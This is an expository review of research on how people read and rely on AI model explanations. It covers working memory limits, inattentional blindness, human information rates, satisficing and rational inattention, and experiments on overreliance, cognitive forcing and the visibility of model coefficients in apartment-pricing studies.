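The same distinction applies to other kinds of explanation. A rule that refuses a loan when four conditions are all met is easy to check because the reader can check each condition in turn. A feature attribution is also easy to read term by term. But if the inputs interact inside the model, a list of single scores gives the reader less to hold in mind because it omits the difficult part, which is how the inputs depended on one another.

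The reader must also see how to split the problem into parts. The reply to critics includes this puzzle: "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" If Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is day $x$, the puzzle becomes $x+5-2-1=6$, so $x=4$ and tomorrow is Wednesday. Most people find the equation easy and the puzzle hard, because they already know the steps for solving equations but have to understand the puzzle's whole structure before they can plan any steps.

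### What counts as one item

These limits apply to chunks, which are groups of items that a person remembers as one unit because they already know how the items belong together. The letters C, I and A are one chunk to most Americans but three to someone who has never heard of the agency. In experiments by Cowan and a colleague, people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs of words they had learned beforehand, so they remembered about twice as many words with pairs.

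Practice can greatly increase how much a person recalls. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student who could at first repeat back about seven digits, like most people, but could repeat 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for a mile. When the researchers tested him on letters, he could recall only about six. His working memory hadn't grown, but he had learned many digit patterns. Chess masters similarly remember boards using chunks that novices don't have, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) mentions.

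It is less clear how quickly people can form new chunks. Oberauer notes that if they could do it in a few seconds with any material, they could extend their capacity indefinitely, and experiments with arbitrary pairs suggest that it takes much longer. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) designed a test with up to 12 items in four sets, for example three colours, three characters, three grid locations and three shapes. Every trial starts with a set of three, and the test measures how much the later sets interfere with memory for it. Adding three shapes should interfere more than adding one if people store each item separately, but equally if they instantly turn each set into a chunk. The result could also fall in between, since someone might link two of the colours and store the third alone.

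Earlier experiments found that people remember spoken digits better when pauses divide them into groups, though new groupings generally help less than familiar chunks. By analogy, grouping the parts of an explanation sensibly should help a first-time reader somewhat, and long experience with that type of explanation should help her more.

A specialist may therefore take in far more than four details of a familiar explanation. Someone who has studied hundreds of feature attributions for credit decisions might recognise a whole display as the usual pattern for a young applicant with a short credit history. That pattern would count as one item in working memory, leaving room for three more about whatever is unusual in this case. The advantage should be limited to familiar kinds of material, as the student's was to digits. A cardiologist has chunks for symptoms but none for neural network diagrams,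 and a machine learning engineer may have the reverse.

Chunking also helps less when a person has to use what is inside a chunk. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan compare working memory to a few pointers, each of which indicates where to find something in long-term memory. A person needs only one pointer to hold on to a whole chunk, but when she unpacks it to use its contents, each item needs its own. So our credit specialist can remember "the usual pattern" with one pointer, but if the model has gone wrong because of how two inputs within that pattern interact, she has to unpack the pattern to find out. The participants in Halford and colleagues' study had experience with interactions in general, but that wasn't enough for them to understand a five-way interaction they had never seen before.

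### Missing what is in plain sight

A reader has to attend to something on a screen before it can enter working memory. *Selective attention on representations in working memory* (Ku, 2018) reviews experiments in which a cue indicates which of several remembered items people are about to need. Memory for that item improves, even though the items are no longer visible when the cue appears. Researchers disagree about whether memory for the other items gets worse as a result. Distractions and interruptions both impair memory, and after an interruption people also have to recover what they were thinking about.

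People paying attention to one thing can also fail to notice another, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers counted the passes in a basketball game, and many failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran a similar test on experts doing their normal work. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each set had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images.

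Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* says they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked straight at it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* reports that they could scroll for as long as they liked and passed the gorilla more than four times on average. When the researchers showed them the image afterwards, all of them saw it.

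Expertise gave only limited protection. The radiologists did slightly better than novices, none of whom noticed the gorilla in the same task. Skilled basketball players are also more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the original video. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), which discusses both results, argues that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness.

The radiologists had been asked to find nodules and had no reason to look for gorillas, so it would be unfair to call this a failure on their part. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) describes similar tests with things a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass. According to the same review, finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others, although this may not always be inattentional blindness.

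The experiment is worrying for interpretability because people often hope that explanations will reveal problems nobody thought to look for. An engineer checking whether a hospital model relies on sensible symptoms might confirm that it does and overlook a line showing that it also relies on which scanner took the image. No one has shown that people miss such things in explanations as often as they miss the gorilla. But the radiologists recognised the gorilla instantly afterwards, which suggests that an easy remedy is to tell readers what sorts of problem might be there.

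### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people process information at about 10 bits per second, judging by their behaviour, while their senses gather about a billion. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Their method is to give a person a task and ask how unpredictable her actions are, counting only the differences that matter to the task. If $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about her next action, and $H(A\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything she has done so far, then her actions carry

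$$I=H(A)-H(A\mid C)$$

The second term is noise, which is zero for someone who makes no mistakes. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or two words per second, at about five characters per word. Each character carries only about one bit, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore $2\times5\times1=10$ bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, since it doesn't change the text.

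To check that slow fingers aren't responsible, they looked at people who study something first and act later. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. They collected many such figures:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
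| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Following a spoken presentation | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

Zheng and Meister think many of these estimates are reliable to within a factor of two. The rate for reading, the most relevant activity here, is well above the headline figure. They base their range for reading on eye movements. The eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds, during which they take in seven to nine letters. Xie and Alanwar cite a speed of 238 words per minute for adults reading non-fiction, which the typist's formula converts to about 20 bits per second.

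The answer also depends on the unit. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) collects estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second if we count sounds but only about 13 if we count words. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the higher figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. Other laboratory methods give lower numbers. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that the processes that select and prioritise information handle 3 to 4 bits per second.

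The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski make the main published objection. They argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the nervous system's neurons and most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include reading an explanation.

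Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measurements come from visible behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never gets expressed. Jiang also notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's background. "It's using the scanner type again" contains perhaps 35 bits by the typist's formula, but an experienced colleague could learn most of what she needs to know from it. Bits per second measure how fast new distinctions arrive, not how much a person understands.

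Zheng and Meister argue that many people's impression of taking in much more than this at a glance is an illusion. We see colour and fine detail well only near the centre of our gaze, but the whole scene seems sharp because we find detail wherever we look. A user who has glanced over a dashboard may similarly feel that she has absorbed all of it.

The rate at which people absorb information is not much of an obstacle to reading a short explanation. A 500-word explanation contains about 2,500 bits, which takes about two minutes to read at 20 bits per second. But the rate is a huge obstacle to understanding a large model directly. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at the human limit day and night for 100 years would acquire about $3\times10^{10}$ bits. A language model with eight billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains about four times as much. Much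 of that storage may be redundant, but no one could learn such a model by reading its parameters, so people have to rely on explanations that leave out nearly all of it.

### With hours, notes and software

Psychologists who measure working memory deliberately remove what makes ordinary thinking easier. They show arbitrary items for a fraction of a second, discourage grouping and don't allow notes. This is a sensible way to measure working memory capacity, but we can infer little from the results about how much an engineer with a notebook can understand in an afternoon.

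Even simple aids can make a large difference. Young children struggle to work out an order in their heads from statements such as "a is greater than b" and "b is greater than c". The *Relational Complexity Metric* reply reports that they do much better when they can arrange blocks as the statements arrive, because they never have to consider more than one relation at a time. An adult can break down a four-way interaction in a similar way by drawing one graph for each value of the fourth variable and writing down what each shows.

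A participant who suspects the apartment model of overvaluing bathrooms could also use software to price the same apartment with one bathroom instead of three. The prediction would fall from about $1,476,000 to $776,000, and she would only have to judge whether two extra bathrooms are worth $700,000, without remembering any coefficients.

Notes help less with understanding how the pieces fit together. The reply to critics illustrates this with proportions. Anyone can check that 4/8 equals 12/24 in two easy steps, by working out each fraction separately. But to see why that procedure is valid, or to come up with it, a person has to grasp how all four numbers are related. Similarly, an engineer with a notebook can follow a method of any length but may still be unable to work out which method a new explanation requires.

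Extra time doesn't prevent inattentional blindness either, since the radiologists could scroll for as long as they wanted. The participant with the pricing software gets her answer only if she thinks to ask about bathrooms.

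## Whether people make the effort to read an explanation

People who could follow an explanation may still not read it, since reading takes effort and the model's answer is already on the screen. In the 1950s Herbert Simon rejected economists' picture of people as comparing every option and choosing the best, and proposed bounded rationality instead. A boundedly rational person often stops looking after finding an option that meets some standard. This is called satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

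A participant in the apartment experiment would be satisficing if she checked that the model adds value for bathrooms, thought that sounded right and accepted the $1.5 million. Kaur and colleagues give another example in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. A model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, and an analyst has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 sounds plausible, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it doesn't work for someone in first class. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 sounds just as plausible, and it does work. Whether an analyst who satisfices gets the right answer therefore depends on how good her sense of what is plausible is.

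### Practitioners in a hurry

Kaur and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools encourage satisficing. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting any data. The 119 participants had worked with machine learning for a little over three years on average. Each got a programming notebook containing census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove and why the model had misclassified a particular person.

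The control group had no interpretability tool. To see why the model behaved a certain way, they had to find and run the code themselves, with optional hints. Two groups got ready-made charts, one from a transparent model and the other from SHAP applied to a black-box model. The last two groups got interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let people filter the data, edit an input and see how the prediction changed.

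| Group | People | Minutes spent | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Charts, transparent model | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| Charts, SHAP | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with static charts spent between a fifth and a quarter of the control group's time. Kaur and colleagues describe them as 17% less accurate, which is the gap in percentage points between the control group and the SHAP group. The difference in accuracy is more worrying than the difference in time, which is not a concern in itself because the control group had code to write and tools are supposed to save work.

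The tool users' scores look even worse when compared with chance. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone ticking boxes at random would have scored 40%. Kaur and colleagues attribute the low scores to satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, because the tool users often chose answers that were plausible but wrong. But three of the five options were plausible by design, so random ticking would produce a plausible answer 60% of the time. The four tool groups chose one in 280 of their 470 answers, which is also 60%, so we can't tell from these totals whether people were satisficing or barely trying. Better evidence for satisficing is that the most popular plausible answers were the ones that looked most obvious on the charts, which suggests that people at least glanced at the charts.

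The researchers had hoped interactive tools would make people engage more. The tools made the task feel harder, but people didn't spend longer on it or answer more accurately. One participant called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur and colleagues think people stopped early with the static charts because the charts seemed so easy, and gave up on the interactive tools because using them was so tiring. The control group read more documentation, wrote more of their own code, and were less confident in their answers.

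The control group also had access to explanations, because the hints included code for producing some and, for one question, a finished chart. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones that take effort to get. Participants received a $25 gift card regardless of how well they answered, so they had little reason to take their time.

We can't tell from the experiment what happens when people use a tool for months. Participants had a single session with someone else's data and model, whereas an engineer who opens the same dashboard every week learns where to look and faces the consequences of missing something. Practice may help a little, since people who had spent more hours with interpretability tools fell for the visually obvious wrong answer less often. But experience explained only about 9% of the variation, and it didn't make satisficing in general less likely.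 People who choose to spend many hours with such tools may also differ from others in other relevant ways.

### When skipping the explanation is the best policy

Someone who skips an explanation isn't necessarily being lazy or careless. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, people choose how much to learn by comparing the benefit with the cost of attention. The usual version measures uncertainty by entropy, $H$, in bits, and charges a price $\lambda$ for each bit of uncertainty removed. The person chooses what to learn so as to maximise

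$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}]-\lambda\,\bigl(H_{\text{before}}-\mathbb{E}[H_{\text{after}}]\bigr)$$

Suppose a user must accept or reject a model's answer. The answer is right with probability $p$, which is above one half, and a correct decision is worth $s$ to her. If she doesn't read the explanation, she should accept the answer and expect to earn $sp$. If she reads it, she ends up with some new probability $q$ that the answer is right. Her original uncertainty is the same whatever she does, so she wants to maximise the average of

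$$s\max(q,1-q)+\lambda H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $q$. This expression has two equally high peaks, one where she is fairly sure that the answer is right and one where she is equally sure that it is wrong. The slope is zero at the upper peak:

$$s+\lambda\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{q}{1-q}=2^{s/\lambda}$$

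If her starting belief lies between the peaks, she gains by reading until she reaches one of them. If it is already at the upper peak or beyond it, more reading costs more than it brings in. She should therefore skip the explanation whenever

$$s\le\lambda\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The more accurate a model is, the more must be at stake before a sensible person opens its explanation. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the base-2 logarithm of the odds is 2, so reading is worthwhile only if a correct decision is worth more than twice the effort of taking in one bit of information. For a model that is right 94% of the time, the odds are about 16 to 1 and the logarithm is about 4, so a correct decision has to be worth more than about four times that effort.

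Even when she does read, she shouldn't read everything. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and a correct decision is worth three times as much to her as the effort of taking in one bit of information. She then stops reading once she is 8-to-1 sure that the model is right or that it is wrong. She decides correctly 89% of the time instead of 80%, but she still accepts 49% of the model's wrong answers. A researcher would call this substantial overreliance, but doing better would take more effort than the improvement is worth to her.

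The calculation assumes that, with enough effort, she can get exactly the information she wants about whether the model is right. Many explanations contain little of that information, which is another reason to skip them. It also assumes that she knows the model's accuracy and how much effort the reading will take before she starts, and a real user could easily misjudge both.

### Advice that stops people from checking

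People can often investigate further after seeing a model's output. A doctor with a risk score can still order a test, and an analyst can look at the raw data. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study how advice changes this investigation. They assume, as above, a rational person who weighs the value of information against the effort of getting it, and they judge the quality of her final decision without subtracting that effort. This is often the right measure for an organisation or a patient, who bears the consequences of the decision but doesn't make the effort.

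They prove that AI advice never makes decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, but that it can if there are three. In their example, 30% of patients have a mild condition, and treating them scores 1 point. Another 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful, and treating them scores −3. The remaining 10% are severe cases, and treating them scores 3. Leaving any patient untreated scores 0. The doctor loses about 0.7 points for each bit of information taken in.

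Without AI, investigating is worth the doctor's effort. She treats about 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the mild ones and 1% of the patients whom treatment would harm, for an average score of 0.36 per patient. If an AI system identifies the severe cases perfectly, she treats those patients without further checks. Of the remaining patients, a third are mild cases and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Treatment therefore looks more likely to harm than help, and finding the mild cases is no longer worth the effort. She treats none of the remaining patients, and the average score falls to 0.30. The doctor is still better off, because her own score, after subtracting effort, rises from 0.12 to 0.30.

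This complicates the argument that people who do worse with a correct explanation must have failed to use it properly. If attention takes effort, they may have used the explanation sensibly and stopped looking at everything else. Chen, Lin and Huang also show that making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse, and that as advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better. These results are mathematical, so they don't show how often such losses occur in practice.

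### Paying people to solve mazes

If people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way, they should read more when reading is easy, when the task is hard to do alone and when more is at stake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested these predictions in five online studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests.

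The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares across. In some conditions, participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the error. Another version of the explanation gave the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up".

The estimates below compare how often people accepted wrong suggestions (overreliance). A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first. The paper doesn't give the scale, but numbers of this size make sense only as differences in log-odds, so the last column converts them to odds ratios.

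| Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted path, easy maze | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| The same, medium maze | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| The same, hard maze | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Written vs highlighted path, medium maze | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| The same, hard maze | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus, hard maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

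In the hard maze, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with the highlighted path. The effect was larger, at 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), in a separate group of participants who could earn bonuses. Written directions were no better than no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help in hard mazes but not in easy ones. The hard-maze result is solid, but the easy-maze estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in hard mazes. People rarely accepted wrong suggestions in easy mazes anyway, so explanations could prevent few of these mistakes. The researchers also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, but it didn't clearly appear.

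In the third study, the researchers made wrong suggestions as obvious as they could by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people do not stubbornly follow suggestions they can plainly see are wrong.

The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an added explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. In a medium maze, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the first difference comes to about two cents.

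Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice rather than an inevitable result of how people think. The bonus study supports this conclusion best. Written directions across a large grid are more tedious than a highlighted path, but they are also harder to hold in working memory, so some people may have tried to follow them and failed. Raising the bonus didn't change the maze or the explanation, so it must have worked by making people try harder. The effect was fairly small for a fiftyfold increase in pay, though. Perhaps participants were already trying because they wanted to do well, and some said they enjoyed the mazes.

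Explanations are also unusually easy to check in mazes, because following the path is enough to verify the answer. The researchers had earlier begun two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted, but stopped both early when no large effect appeared. They argue that people could skim even the longer passages for key words, so the highlighting saved little work. This explanation fits their theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

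### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when and how people see the AI's answer. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision and pushes the person to think, such as a checklist or a required pause. Doctors have used these to reduce diagnostic errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 people recruited online.

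Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. In a quarter of the questions, its list left out the main source of carbohydrates, and it suggested replacing something else. A careful reader could have noticed that an ingredient was missing.

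Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The three forcing designs made people either click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the system pretended to process the image. The researchers analysed the three designs as one group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

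| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Overreliance clearly fell when people were forced to think, though they still caught far fewer errors than people who had no AI. Overall results didn't improve, because people who questioned the AI more also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Reducing overreliance is therefore useful only if people can tell which suggestions to reject. Based on a calculation from the table, people who were forced to think chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. Someone who always followed the AI's suggestion about which ingredient to replace would have been correct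 75% of the time overall, more often than either group.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off with user preference, since participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. But the average ratings hardly differed between designs. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing designs and 3.78 with immediate explanations, and trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs more complex. People might mind the extra effort more after months of use than they did after 13 questions. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that users of consumer products usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals making high-stakes decisions may be more willing to tolerate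 them.

### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a personality trait measured by questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether forcing designs mainly help people who score high on it. When the AI was wrong, high scorers found the best replacement for the right ingredient 11% of the time with forcing designs, compared with 2% without. Low scorers improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. The researchers concluded that forcing designs benefit high scorers more.

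The evidence for this is rather weak. The six-point difference between the gains of nine and three points has a standard error of roughly four points. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally. High scorers went from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%.

Later studies disagree about the role of need for cognition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave some of the checking to the user. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it further, so withholding part of a useful explanation to make people think was counterproductive. *AI Watchdog*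 (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Other researchers found no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change how much explanations helped in hard mazes, but their estimate was 0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49. An unplanned analysis did find a relationship in medium mazes, where explanations made less difference to people who enjoy thinking. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications with various kinds of explanation. People who scored high on the trait didn't differ significantly from those who scored low, either in accuracy or in how mentally demanding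 they found the task. They suggest that the trait may matter less in complex tasks. The trait seems too unreliable to use for deciding who should get which explanation.

### Choice or habit?

Buçinca and colleagues think that people usually form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow it out of habit, rather than analysing each explanation. The mere presence of an explanation may improve that impression. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that the weighing may be subconscious, and Buçinca and colleagues expect people to think harder if something motivates them to.

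Most of the results fit both the view that people calculate whether checking is worth the effort and the view that they accept suggestions out of habit. Higher pay might change the calculation or motivate people to override the habit. Forcing designs might interrupt the habit or make blind acceptance less convenient. The written directions in the maze count against the idea that any explanation increases trust, since people who saw them accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation.

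A better test would hold effort constant and vary only the order. Everyone would estimate the carbohydrates in each ingredient before making a final choice, but half would see the AI's suggestion before making their estimates and half after. If the first group still accepted more wrong suggestions, the effort of checking couldn't be the reason, because both groups would have done the same work, so seeing the suggestion first must have biased their judgement towards it.

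Researchers could also vary pay and the AI's accuracy together. Under rational inattention, a person who is just willing to read explanations from an AI that is right 80% of the time should need twice as much at stake to read explanations from an AI that is right 94% of the time. A general habit of trusting competent systems would also make people read less as accuracy rose, but there is no reason to expect that doubling the pay would exactly offset that drop.

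A third test is whether people know what they have skipped. Someone who deliberately saves effort should realise that her answer is less certain. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the people with tools were more confident than the control group despite being less accurate, and those with static charts believed they had understood everything very quickly. This is evidence that those practitioners, at least, were not simply choosing to save effort. Most likely, people do respond to effort and reward, as the maze studies show, but badly underestimate what they would gain by reading further.

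If that is right, higher stakes alone won't make people read explanations. Attention may also be hardest to spare where the stakes are highest. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which doctors had no time for feature-based explanations of predictions about individual patients, and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

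## How the size and openness of a model affect what people understand

If readers have limited memory and little patience, designers can show them less, either by building a model from fewer inputs or by hiding its workings and displaying only its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both approaches in the four apartment experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and some of the most intuitive ones were wrong.

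### Two coefficients or eight

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, bathrooms and square feet, and others used the eight-feature model. About half of the participants using each model saw its coefficients, and the rest saw a black box. This made four groups, and a fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

The researchers wanted only the presentation to differ. They gave both models the same fixed adjustment and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square feet, and they picked ordinary apartments for which the two predictions rounded to the same $100,000. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, including people whose model ignored six of them. After practising on ten apartments with the real prices revealed, participants priced ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. These are the averages for the ordinary apartments:

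| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own price from the model's | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, clear | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, clear | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

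As the researchers predicted, people with two visible coefficients were best at guessing the model's price. For a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the model adds $350,000 for the bathroom and $925,000 for the area, then subtracts $260,000 to get $1,015,000. Someone who applied this formula correctly would be off only by rounding, but these participants missed by $132,000 on average. People with eight visible coefficients also had the whole formula, but they guessed worse than people who saw no coefficients.

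On ordinary apartments, participants would have done well to follow the model. Its average error was about $180,000, calculated from the prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list in an appendix. The researchers expected people with two visible coefficients to follow the model more closely than people with an eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. Their appendix reports a small effect in the opposite direction, with people who saw coefficients, whether two or eight, straying about $12,000 further from the model's price than people with a black box.

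People should have departed from the model's price for the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, but those who saw the coefficients departed from it less. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, against the model's $1.5 million, and the difference between clear and black-box models was significant (p = 0.003). Seeing the coefficients therefore made people follow the model slightly less when it was roughly right and more when it was badly wrong.

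The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The models predicted $1.1 million or more. For this apartment, seeing the coefficients didn't significantly affect how far people strayed from the model's prediction, but people who saw them ended up further from the real price than those who didn't, and people with no model came closest to it.

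A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused the first group. The main results were the same.

### Why seeing the coefficients made the error harder to correct

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments themselves before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their own. This time, people with a clear model corrected its error on the three-bathroom apartment about as well as people with a black box (p = 0.85).

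Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. The first is that pricing an apartment before seeing the model makes people look at it carefully, so they may notice the surplus bathrooms before any coefficients can distract them. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, participants gave their final price while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People who understood the model well had correctly guessed that its price would be high. People shown a black-box model had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed the participant's own first price instead.

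The fourth experiment separated these reasons. Its 800 participants didn't guess what price the model would predict, so they couldn't anchor on that guess. For the odd apartments, half of them saw a red warning to take the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Average price given | Clear model | Black box | Model's price |
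|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft, no warning | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.5m |
| 726 sq ft, warning | $1.27m | $1.27m | $1.5m |
| 350 sq ft, no warning | $1.03m | $0.92m | $1.1m |
| 350 sq ft, warning | $0.89m | $0.84m | $1.1m |

Without the warning, people with a clear model again corrected the error less, so anchoring on their guesses can't fully explain this. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one apartment and was no longer significant for the other. The researchers conclude that the coefficients had overloaded people and kept them from noticing the layout.

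"Overload" may be too strong a word. This experiment used only the two-feature model, so the display contained two coefficients and a fixed adjustment, which anyone can hold in working memory. The researchers say they mean visual overload, in which items on a screen compete for attention, so the problem would be distraction rather than strain on working memory.

People may also have noticed the three bathrooms but found the price more convincing once they could see how it added up. The warning would help in that case too, since it told them to take the layout into account. The researchers didn't track participants' eyes or ask them to think aloud, so we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. If distraction is the cause, people who see the coefficients should spend less time looking at the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

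The evidence against showing all eight coefficients is weaker because it comes from a post-hoc analysis. The researchers noticed in their charts that the group shown all eight seemed to do worst, then tested it against the other three groups. In both of the first two experiments, this group was worse at guessing the model's price, at following the model when that was wise, and at pricing apartments. It is reassuring that the result repeated, and the difference in guessing the model's price is large. The difference in people's own prices is at most about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average apartment's price. People may also have done worse because they distrusted the negative coefficient for total rooms, rather than because they struggled with eight numbers.

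In a pilot for the third experiment, people did absorb a model. Participants priced an apartment, saw the model's price, revised their own and moved on to the next. Those who could see the model's two coefficients soon began giving first estimates close to its price, apparently because they had learned the coefficients and were using them. This spoiled the design, which needed first estimates that didn't depend on the model, but it is good evidence that people can internalise a very small model in a few minutes, which means they can also internalise its mistakes.

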